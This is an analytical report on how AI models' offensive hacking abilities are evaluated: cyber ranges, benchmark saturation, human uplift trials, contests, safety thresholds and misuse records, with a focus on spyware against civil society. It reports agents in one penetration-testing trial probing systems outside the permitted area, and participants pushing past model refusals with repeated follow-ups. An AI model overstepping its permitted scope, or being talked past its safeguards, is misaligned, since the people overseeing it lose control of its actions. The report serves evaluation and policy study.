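AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, then built its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included defenders watching for intruders. A range can contain many computers with different operating systems, and the agent has to use what it learns on one to reach the next.

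AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker already has a foothold inside a small, undefended network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

With ten million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 corporate steps, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69 percent, but those steps represent only about six of the 14 hours that AISI estimates a human expert would need for the whole attack, because the later steps take longer. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

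Performance also rose with the amount of computing used during the test. Going from ten million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. If a model averages 9.8 steps with ten million tokens and gains 59 percent, it completes about 15.6 with 100 million. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about 21. An operator needs only more money, not more skill, to get this improvement.

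Within months, newer models were finishing both attacks. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since the true success rate on The Last Ones could be from about 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview and from 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5. But completing an attack differs from getting partway through, because an intruder who stops at step 22 may leave without the data.

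AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports on the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. AISI did not plant an attack route in it. AISI gave the models one objective, to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows computers, and left them to work out everything else.

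GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of a security expert's work at the $500,000 salary that DeepMind's researchers assumed.

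These results have substantial caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' stronger security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the attack easier than AISI had intended.

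Some of these caveats matter less for civil society than for a large company. A small NGO has no security staff watching its network at night either, and its office computers may be worse protected than Zero Energy's. But it probably keeps its email and documents with a cloud provider, and Zero Energy has no cloud services. Attacking the NGO's office network might therefore yield little that the attacker could not get more easily by stealing a password.

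Ranges are relevant to what an attacker does after getting into an organisation's network. A hack-for-hire group might have to move between computers to find a newspaper's files. Someone who has installed Pegasus on a target's phone usually doesn't, because everything is on that one device. Ranges also give some evidence about whether an agent can manage a long operation without supervision, which could help attackers who run many servers or accounts. They don't test breaking into phones, and they contain no real users to deceive.

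### Which tests have run out of room

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer show which of them is stronger or how much a new model has improved. Cybench seems to be saturated, and it is not among the five capability tests in the Opus 5 system card. AISI's short challenges have reached the limit of the time horizons they can measure, and the strongest models can now complete The Last Ones.

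Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from an outside evaluator. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges. The table combines Irregular's results on short challenges with AISI's results and the OpenAI scores that Willison lists.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | None |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | Plenty |
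| Irregular: network attacks | 94% | 100% | None |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | None |
| Irregular: evasion | 51% | 52% | Plenty |
| Zero Energy | No run solved | Every completed run solved | Only in speed and cost |

The evasion score is the most relevant to spyware, which has to stay hidden. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40 percent on evasion and 6 percent on exploitation. Irregular may have changed its challenges since then, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the later ones. Still, exploitation appears to have risen to a perfect score while evasion has barely improved. Hiding from automated monitoring may also be a different skill from leaving no trace on a phone for the Citizen Lab to find.

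GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on Irregular's short challenges. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A current iPhone in Lockdown Mode is about as hardened as consumer products get, though Irregular's targets may not have resembled one.

OpenAI's *path to astra* sets out two conditions, either of which would put a model at the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the level of ability that concerns OpenAI most. The model would have to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Tests of an agent working alone suit both conditions. But a spyware vendor's own experts can step in when a model gets stuck, so a model could save the vendor a great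 deal of money while remaining below the threshold.

Zero Energy went from unsolved to fully solved in one step, so there are no intermediate scores to show a trend. Models that solve it every time can still be compared on time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast, at about 40 percent of the cost. These figures are arguably more useful than a solve rate for estimating uplift, because the estimate is about attackers' costs. Evaluators could report them for older tests too, along with the number of attempts and what a human expert would charge for the same work.

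## Trials with human attackers

Tests of agents working alone can't measure uplift directly, because that requires comparing an attacker with AI to the same attacker without it. Nobody can observe both on the same task, since a person who has solved it once already knows the solution the second time. A randomised controlled trial instead randomly assigns people to a group with AI or a control group without it, and gives both groups the same tasks. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them roughly equal in talent, experience and motivation, so any clear difference in their results is probably due to AI.

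An older study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), describes a test of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Without random groups, any improvement in the second hour could be due to AI, practice or an easier set of challenges.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects problems with randomised trials from 16 researchers experienced in running them. One is that people in the control group can cheat, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, a true gain of 18 percentage points would look like about 14. Another is that AI companies update their models during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity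 study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests.

### RAND's trial for the UK government

AISI commissioned the American research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

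The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours. Those with AI used chatbots based on leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
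| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Most of the estimated gains in completing a chain were statistically insignificant, and so were the speed-ups. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later task.

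The efficacy uplift from an 18-point gain depends on the starting completion rate. A rise from 2 to 20 percent is a tenfold uplift, while a rise from 60 to 78 percent is only 1.3-fold.

The speed-ups are harder to interpret because they cover only the participants who finished. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time, and the measured speed-up would understate the benefit. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because AI affects who finishes.

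Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40 percent (roughly 16 of the about 78 people in the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift with safeguards in place, unlike AISI's tests on its hardest cyber range. Refusals might have slowed down an attacker running an open model less.

### What an insignificant result can hide

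Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A difference that does not meet this threshold could plausibly be due to chance, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and 12 complete a task without AI and 19 with it. The gain is about 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 39. The result is not statistically significant, but AI could still have more than doubled the completion rate. If the true rates were 30 and 48 percent, a trial of this size would find no significant effect about six times in ten.

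Researchers would need about 220 novices, 110 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. RAND's whole sample was smaller than that. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take almost 1,400 people in each group. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, which is enough to detect large effects but usually too few to detect modest ones.

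The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. The observed difference is 13 percentage points, but with 40 people in each of the four groups, its margin of error would be about 30 points.

The harder chains are more informative. If none of 78 people with AI had completed one, the true completion rate for similar people would probably be below 4 percent. RAND found almost no completions, which is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not let most such people carry out a difficult attack in a day. But the result doesn't rule out a large relative increase from a very low rate. A trial this small could easily miss a thirtyfold rise from 0.1 to 3 percent, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people are willing to try.

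### The same challenges, a few months later

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a very different result four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, the price of little more than an hour of a participant's time at $15 an hour. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

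Both results can be true, because the second test used newer models that worked as agents rather than chatbots. Someone using a chatbot has to explain the problem, understand the advice, carry it out and report what went wrong, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent does all of this itself and can try again within seconds.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, found direct evidence that people can limit what AI achieves in hacking. They studied 41 participants who had an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest, and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. Poor instructions and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico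 Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. Novices with AI did much better than novices without it, but the AI models often did better still alone.

RAND changed both the model and how the model worked between its two studies, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two changes. The trial estimated how many people succeed with AI's help, while the follow-up showed that an agent can succeed with hardly any help from a person. Neither study included defenders who could notice the attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should.

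The trial was already out of date when it was published, because its newest models were about nine months old. At AISI's estimated rate, time horizons for hacking tasks grow almost fourfold in that time. Rerunning a trial on a new model requires new participants who haven't seen the tasks, but researchers can instead give the old tasks to a new agent, as RAND did. If the agent solves them all cheaply, the trial's estimate of what novices can achieve probably no longer holds.

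### Experienced testers with an agent

The best evidence on whether a person adds anything to what an AI agent can do alone comes from penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. All but one person in each group had at least established hands-on experience. Participants spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated company network, and experts scored the weaknesses each participant found.

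The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without it. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, either person in a pair would be equally likely to score higher, and a split at least this lopsided would occur in only about one in 2,500 trials. This trial could detect an effect with a quarter as many participants as RAND's because the effect was large and the matching removed much of the variation in skill.

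Points only roughly measure what an attacker gets. A better measure may be whether the tester got past the outer systems and into the internal network. With AI, 13 of 20 people did so, compared with three of 20 without it. That is an efficacy uplift of 4.3, although the ratio is uncertain because only three people in the control group succeeded.

The same agent working alone scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on a system that led no further. One tester who got stuck at the same place told the agent to move on, and then got in elsewhere. The agent ran alone only once, so a second attempt might have succeeded. Still, the result suggests that experienced people help by directing the agent on long, open-ended tasks, even if novices mostly get in the way on short ones.

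AI fees were roughly $7.50 per person for the day, about 5 percent of what the researchers paid the participants. A hack-for-hire group with experienced staff could clearly afford that.

The agent also made mistakes that could hurt an attacker more than the fees would. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 tested systems outside the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that tests systems other than its targets gives defenders more chances to notice it. Reviewers also rejected a quarter of the weaknesses that the AI group reported, compared with about a fifth for the group without AI.

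The highest score in the study, 158, went to a participant without AI, and the best score with AI was 135.

### The NeuroGrid competition

The training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. Every team in the comparison attempted at least one challenge, and 73 percent of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

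The AI-assisted teams' advantage shrank among the best teams:

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25 percent | 2.84 times |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 times |
| Top 5 percent | 1.69 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But among the top 5 percent, the AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast. It is less clear whether they were faster overall. Hack The Box says they were 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average.

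The headline figure of 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company averaged the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40 percent of the time and another 5 percent, and human-only teams solve them 20 percent and 1 percent of the time, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, but the AI-assisted teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the company's figures are 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without, a ratio of 1.7.

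A bigger problem is that the teams chose which group to join. Setting up an AI agent takes skill and commitment, so the AI-assisted teams may well have been stronger to begin with. The human-only side included people competing alone, such as diemoeve, who finished in the top four in *Neurogrid CTF*. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests many were beginners or gave up early.

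In a later contest, Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, compared with only 16 of the next 75 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). The agents may have put those teams at the top, or the best teams may have been the first to adopt them. Hack The Box acknowledges in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* that this pattern "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance".

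The label "AI-assisted" also overstates the human role in some NeuroGrid teams. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth on the AI side and captured 38 of the 45 hidden strings. Its owner solved nothing by hand, and only started the agent and prompted it to continue when it gave up. The winning agent, from the company Alias Robotics, captured 41, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). NeuroGrid therefore partly compares people with AI agents, but estimating uplift requires comparing people with and without AI.

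Hack The Box sells training in security and in the use of AI agents, and its report advises companies to invest in both. This is a reason for caution about the report's conclusions, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. NeuroGrid is decent evidence that agents were already competitive with most contest teams in late 2025, but it is little help in estimating how much any given team would have gained from using one.

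### Which attackers the participants resemble

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins.

| Participants | Closest attackers | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's novices | Individuals with no hacking experience | A determined person can keep trying for months |
| RAND's technical participants | New staff at a hack-for-hire group | An employer can supply training and tools |
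| The penetration testers | Experienced hack-for-hire staff and some state hackers | The testers had no need to stay hidden |
| NeuroGrid's top teams | Perhaps a spyware vendor's exploit developers | Contest challenges are much shorter than building a phone exploit chain |

Novice uplift matters most for people who could not attack anyone before. Even the onboarding effect could be important for them, since someone who would have given up after an hour might persist until something works. Novice uplift matters less to a hack-for-hire group, which already trains its recruits, although AI might let it hire cheaper ones. The trials with penetration testers are a better guide to these groups' technical work. Much of their other work is deception. The phishing experiments test this, but they mostly compare messages and don't give attackers a whole operation to run.

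Time saved is a better measure of AI's value to a spyware vendor than the share of people who complete a task. The vendor's experts can already build exploit chains, so AI could halve the time they need without changing their success rate. A trial that counted only completions would miss that saving. RAND's technical participants were 1.4 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. A speed-up of that size across all of NSO's $59 million in research spending for 2024 would save the company about $17 million a year. This figure is only an illustration, because RAND's participants were not exploit developers and not all research spending is labour.

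A month-long trial with 40 phone exploit specialists would cost almost $1.7 million in wages alone, at the $500,000 salary that DeepMind's researchers assumed. The 40 penetration testers were paid about $6,000 in total for their day's work. The specialists would also be hard to recruit. Their employers could measure how much time AI saves them, but a spyware vendor has little reason to publish the results.

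These trials also leave out the government officers who use licensed spyware. Those officers don't need to hack anything, so neither novice nor expert hackers represent them well. A closer match would be a trial in which analysts search a large collection of messages for the names of a protest's organisers, with and without AI.

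## What current evaluations leave out

Researchers have tested AI's ability to attack software far more thoroughly than its ability to do the rest of a surveillance campaign. The table compares the steps of documented campaigns with the nearest public tests. Judgements about which steps limit campaigns are based on a small, incomplete record.

| Step | Does it limit campaigns? | Nearest public test | What the test misses |
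|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a target | Rarely for well-known critics, more often for people the state has yet to identify | Profiling accuracy in phishing experiments | Searching a whole community for people to watch |
| Building an exploit chain | Yes, for licensed spyware | ExploitGym and ExploitBench | Updated phones, complete chains, staying hidden |
| Deceiving the target | Yes, for hack-for-hire groups | Click rates for AI-written emails | Wary targets, repeated attempts, whether a click leads to a break-in |
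| Delivering spyware without a click | Rarely, if the state can use a phone network or buy delivery through advertisements | None | The whole step |
| Running servers and spyware | Seldom | Cyber ranges | Phones, and investigators who look months later |
| Reading stolen data | Probably, for states with large collections | None built for it, though general tests of reading long documents come close | Slang, audio, rare languages, the cost of mistakes |
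| Acting on the findings | Possibly, once AI does the reading | None | Whether the state has enough officers |

AI developers' own tests have similar gaps. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists six skills that cyber evaluations cover: reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using hacking tools, and network operations. The list does not include reading what an attacker has stolen. Three of the six member firms cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair ordinary software.

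### Updated phones and expert users

There are practical reasons why no public test uses a current phone. Evaluators can easily copy a Linux computer into thousands of sealed environments, which is much harder with an iPhone. Tests on known flaws are also easier to score than tests on unknown ones, because the evaluator already has the answer.

Tests can use more recent flaws, however. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal test from newly disclosed, serious flaws because a model may have seen older ones in training. In that test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days. This is better evidence about its ability to attack updated software than its perfect score on published flaws is.

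Current evaluations don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do against an iPhone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find and exploit new flaws in "many well-protected systems", while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be correct, because evaluators have no common definition of "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes little consensus even on what counts as best practice in security.

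The industry's frameworks also mostly address people with limited skills. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who it suggests may get less immediate value from AI but could do great harm. Trials with novices can't show how much time AI would save a spyware vendor's staff.

### Deceiving one person and reading a million messages

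Counting clicks is a reasonable way to test mass phishing, but even then it can mislead. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, how convincingly a model writes is a poor measure of how much it helps a scammer.

A hack-for-hire group is hired to get into a particular journalist's email, so it can't switch to an easier target. Suppose model A's messages always fool the same trusting 20 percent of people, while each message from model B has a 10 percent chance of fooling any given person. In an experiment with one message per person, model A looks twice as good. After ten messages per person, model A's messages have still fooled only 20 percent of the targets, while model B's have fooled about 65 percent.

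Accuracy scores can be just as misleading when a model reads stolen data. Suppose police hold a million messages, of which 100 matter to them. A model finds 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000 messages. An analyst who reads 1,000 messages an hour could check the flagged messages in about ten hours, whereas reading all the messages would take 1,000 hours. But if the police skip the check, they will treat more than 100 innocent messages as suspicious for every one that matters. An evaluation would need to report both the labour saved and the false accusations.

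### Defenders who notice

The Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of defenders as a weakness of cyber ranges, and RAND's researchers have called for tests that include defenders. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that evaluators are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells tests of this kind, so it benefits from this view, but his claim is supported by the fact that most public ranges have no defenders.

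The main defenders of civil society are often phone makers, email providers and forensic investigators, who may discover an attack months after it succeeded. If each infection has a 1 percent chance of exposing the exploit chain, a spyware vendor can expect about 100 infections before losing it. If a chain built with AI leaves more traces and raises that chance to 2 percent, the vendor can expect only about 50. A test that ends when the exploit works would give both chains the same score.

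### Harm without a price

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to compare developers' thresholds, based on expected harm. It measures harm from cyberattacks in dollars, as SaferAI does. As an illustration, it estimates that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in harm, without subtracting any harm that defensive uses of AI might prevent. Phishing, business email fraud and common malware account for about 73 percent of that.

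Anterola and colleagues compare their results with a $1 billion benchmark from SB 53, a California law on AI safety. The law also covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but few campaigns against activists would directly cause that much harm.

Anterola and colleagues allow a different unit of harm for each kind of risk, and use casualties rather than dollars for biological weapons. An estimate for civil society could count arrests, people driven into exile and sources who stop talking to journalists. It should probably keep separate totals, because any exchange rate between a year in prison and a lost source would be arbitrary. Causation is also hard to establish. If a journalist flees after a hack, a threat and a colleague's arrest, nobody can say how much the hack contributed.

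### Would help for spyware cross a threshold?

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of "severe harm" and has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the wording of the Critical threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single threshold for cyberattacks.

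The table quotes the key words of these thresholds. The wording for OpenAI's High threshold and for the Amazon, Meta and Microsoft thresholds comes from the Frontier Model Forum and was current in January 2026. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Threshold | Central wording | Would faster exploit work at a spyware vendor cross it? | Would faster reading by a government customer cross it? |
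|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Probably, if the model automates exploits | Perhaps, if surveillance counts as a cyber operation |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Not if experts have to guide the model | No |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Only if the attacks do enough damage | Unlikely |
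| Amazon | New flaws and automated exploits for "a moderately skilled actor" | Not if only experts benefit | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | "reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities" before defenders can fix them | Yes, if the model automates the work | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" for an expert, well-resourced attacker | Perhaps, if the strategy is new | No |

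Of the wordings here, only Microsoft's mentions expert attackers, but a vendor could build familiar exploit chains more cheaply without finding a novel strategy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyber operations. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An earlier version discussed cyber operations without setting a firm threshold, and Anthropic dropped that category in February. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers, although Anterola and colleagues conclude that the company has no cyber threshold.

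These documents deal with extreme harm, so they mostly leave out repression of civil society. A government that hacks 14 activists may do them lasting damage without causing harm on a "severe scale". Google's framework has lower, "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe, including one for chemical and biological weapons. It has none for cyberattacks, though Google says it may add more levels. A tracked cyber level would be a natural place to consider spyware.

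The vague wording of AI companies' safety frameworks makes it hard to say exactly what they exclude. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, but Google's still relies on "severe".

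For the most capable models, it matters more whether safeguards introduced for other reasons would also stop spyware vendors and their customers. GPT-6 Astra has already met OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so additional help for a spyware vendor would not trigger a higher level. Safeguards that block obvious attacks might still miss requests from a vendor's experts, which resemble legitimate security research. A request to summarise a stolen chat archive looks even more innocent, because it resembles ordinary office work. The documented surveillance operations also did not need Anthropic's most capable models, so a threshold based on advanced hacking skills would take effect too late for them.

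Restricting access could help, but only if the screening works. On Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, screening would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Spyware vendors might be unusually hard to screen out because they are often registered companies that employ real security researchers.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a common minimum threshold for stronger safeguards. These would apply once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, is distinguishable from zero with 100 million tokens, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but with the type of interval they chose, one success is always enough. For example, one success in ten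 runs gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The proposal would make companies easier to compare, but the test covers too little of a spyware campaign to be a good trigger for safeguards against the risks to civil society.

The thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Developers also have other ways to respond to misuse. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy, the rules under which it bans accounts.

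### Records of misuse

Misuse records show what attackers ask a model to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) recorded 13,873 actions and matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

About 67 percent of the attackers used Claude to develop malware, 65 percent to disguise code or files, and 56 percent to collect data from compromised computers. Only 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a network, a skill that cyber ranges test heavily. Some 84 percent sought some kind of help avoiding detection, an area that DeepMind's researchers had found evaluators neglected. Evaluators could use such figures to choose what to test, though rare uses can still matter. The 54 attackers who used Claude to move between computers had an average risk score of 56 out of 100,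 compared with 47 for the whole group.

Techniques from ATT&CK's catalogue for phones account for about 1 percent of the recorded actions, or fewer than 150. This is only weak evidence that spyware developers don't use AI, because they would be missing from Anthropic's records if they used other companies' models, ran open-weight models on their own computers or passed as legitimate researchers.

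Uneven detection can also distort estimates of who uses AI. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and the developer catches half of the careless attackers but only a tenth of the careful ones. Its records will contain 50 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to map, so their sample may not represent even the accounts that Anthropic banned.

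The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the potential damage. It does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what these attackers would have achieved without Claude.

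The published mapping sorts attackers by technique, not by victim, so it can't show how many targeted civil society. ATT&CK also has no category for interpreting stolen data. Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for AI agents that run several stages of an attack on their own. Adding the type of victim and the analysis of stolen data would make future records much more useful for estimating the risk to activists. Anthropic's reports on individual surveillance operations already contain some of this information, but there are too few of them to give reliable rates.

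### What a meaningful evaluation would need

Published criticisms and proposals suggest five criteria for evaluating AI's effect on the hacking of civil society. An evaluation should compare results with a known baseline, test a step that limits hacking campaigns, involve a realistic user, measure cost or the number of people reached, and produce findings that are safe to publish. No public test appears to meet all five.

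Developers use different baselines. Google measures added harm against a world "without generative AI". The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing a model with other available resources, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel biological weapons. Suppose profiling an activist takes ten hours without AI, four with a free older model and two with a new one. The work is now five times as fast as it was without AI, which reflects AI's total effect on activists, but releasing the new model only doubled the speed.

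The Frontier Model Forum suggests finding the steps that matter through "bottleneck assessments" of whether a model helps with attack planning, zero-days, complex malware, gaining deeper access or attacking hardened targets autonomously. This list suits attacks on companies and infrastructure, but to cover hack-for-hire groups and government customers, it would also have to include deception and reading stolen data.

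AI can get much better at a skill without removing the bottleneck for attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count of phishing dropped sharply when Freenom stopped giving away web addresses. They infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited mass phishing. A hack-for-hire group needs far fewer web addresses and spends much longer on each target, so it may face different limits. The figures also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

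Realistic users are hard to simulate. Frontier Model Forum notes that a capture-the-flag challenge gives the model an explicit objective, whereas a real attacker often has to work out what to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda instead wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. The models answered most of them, with moderate accuracy, but only three questions were about reconnaissance and none were about getting into a system. For spyware, the realistic user might be an experienced exploit developer, a contractor who poses as a journalist's source, or an intelligence officer with no hacking skills, and one test could hardly represent all three.

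Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want evaluations to include economic measures, because attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs or lets them reach more people. Evaluators should report changes in both cost and reach where they can, because a licence cap can stop a spyware customer from turning lower costs into more targets.

The result also has to remain informative as models improve. Following SaferAI's method, Anterola and colleagues look for tests that are not yet saturated, have been replicated by other researchers and are directly relevant to the risk. They rejected Cybench because the best models already solved about 93 percent of it. They chose The Last Ones as their main indicator, though newer models may soon saturate that too.

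### Could such tests help attackers?

The strongest reason not to run these tests is that they could produce weapons or instructions. OpenAI built an internal test from known flaws, but GPT-6 Astra found two unknown ones during it. If a similar test produced an exploit chain for a current phone, and the chain leaked before the maker fixed the flaws, the leak could harm the people the test was meant to protect. A public set of deception tasks could also help someone train a model to deceive people better.

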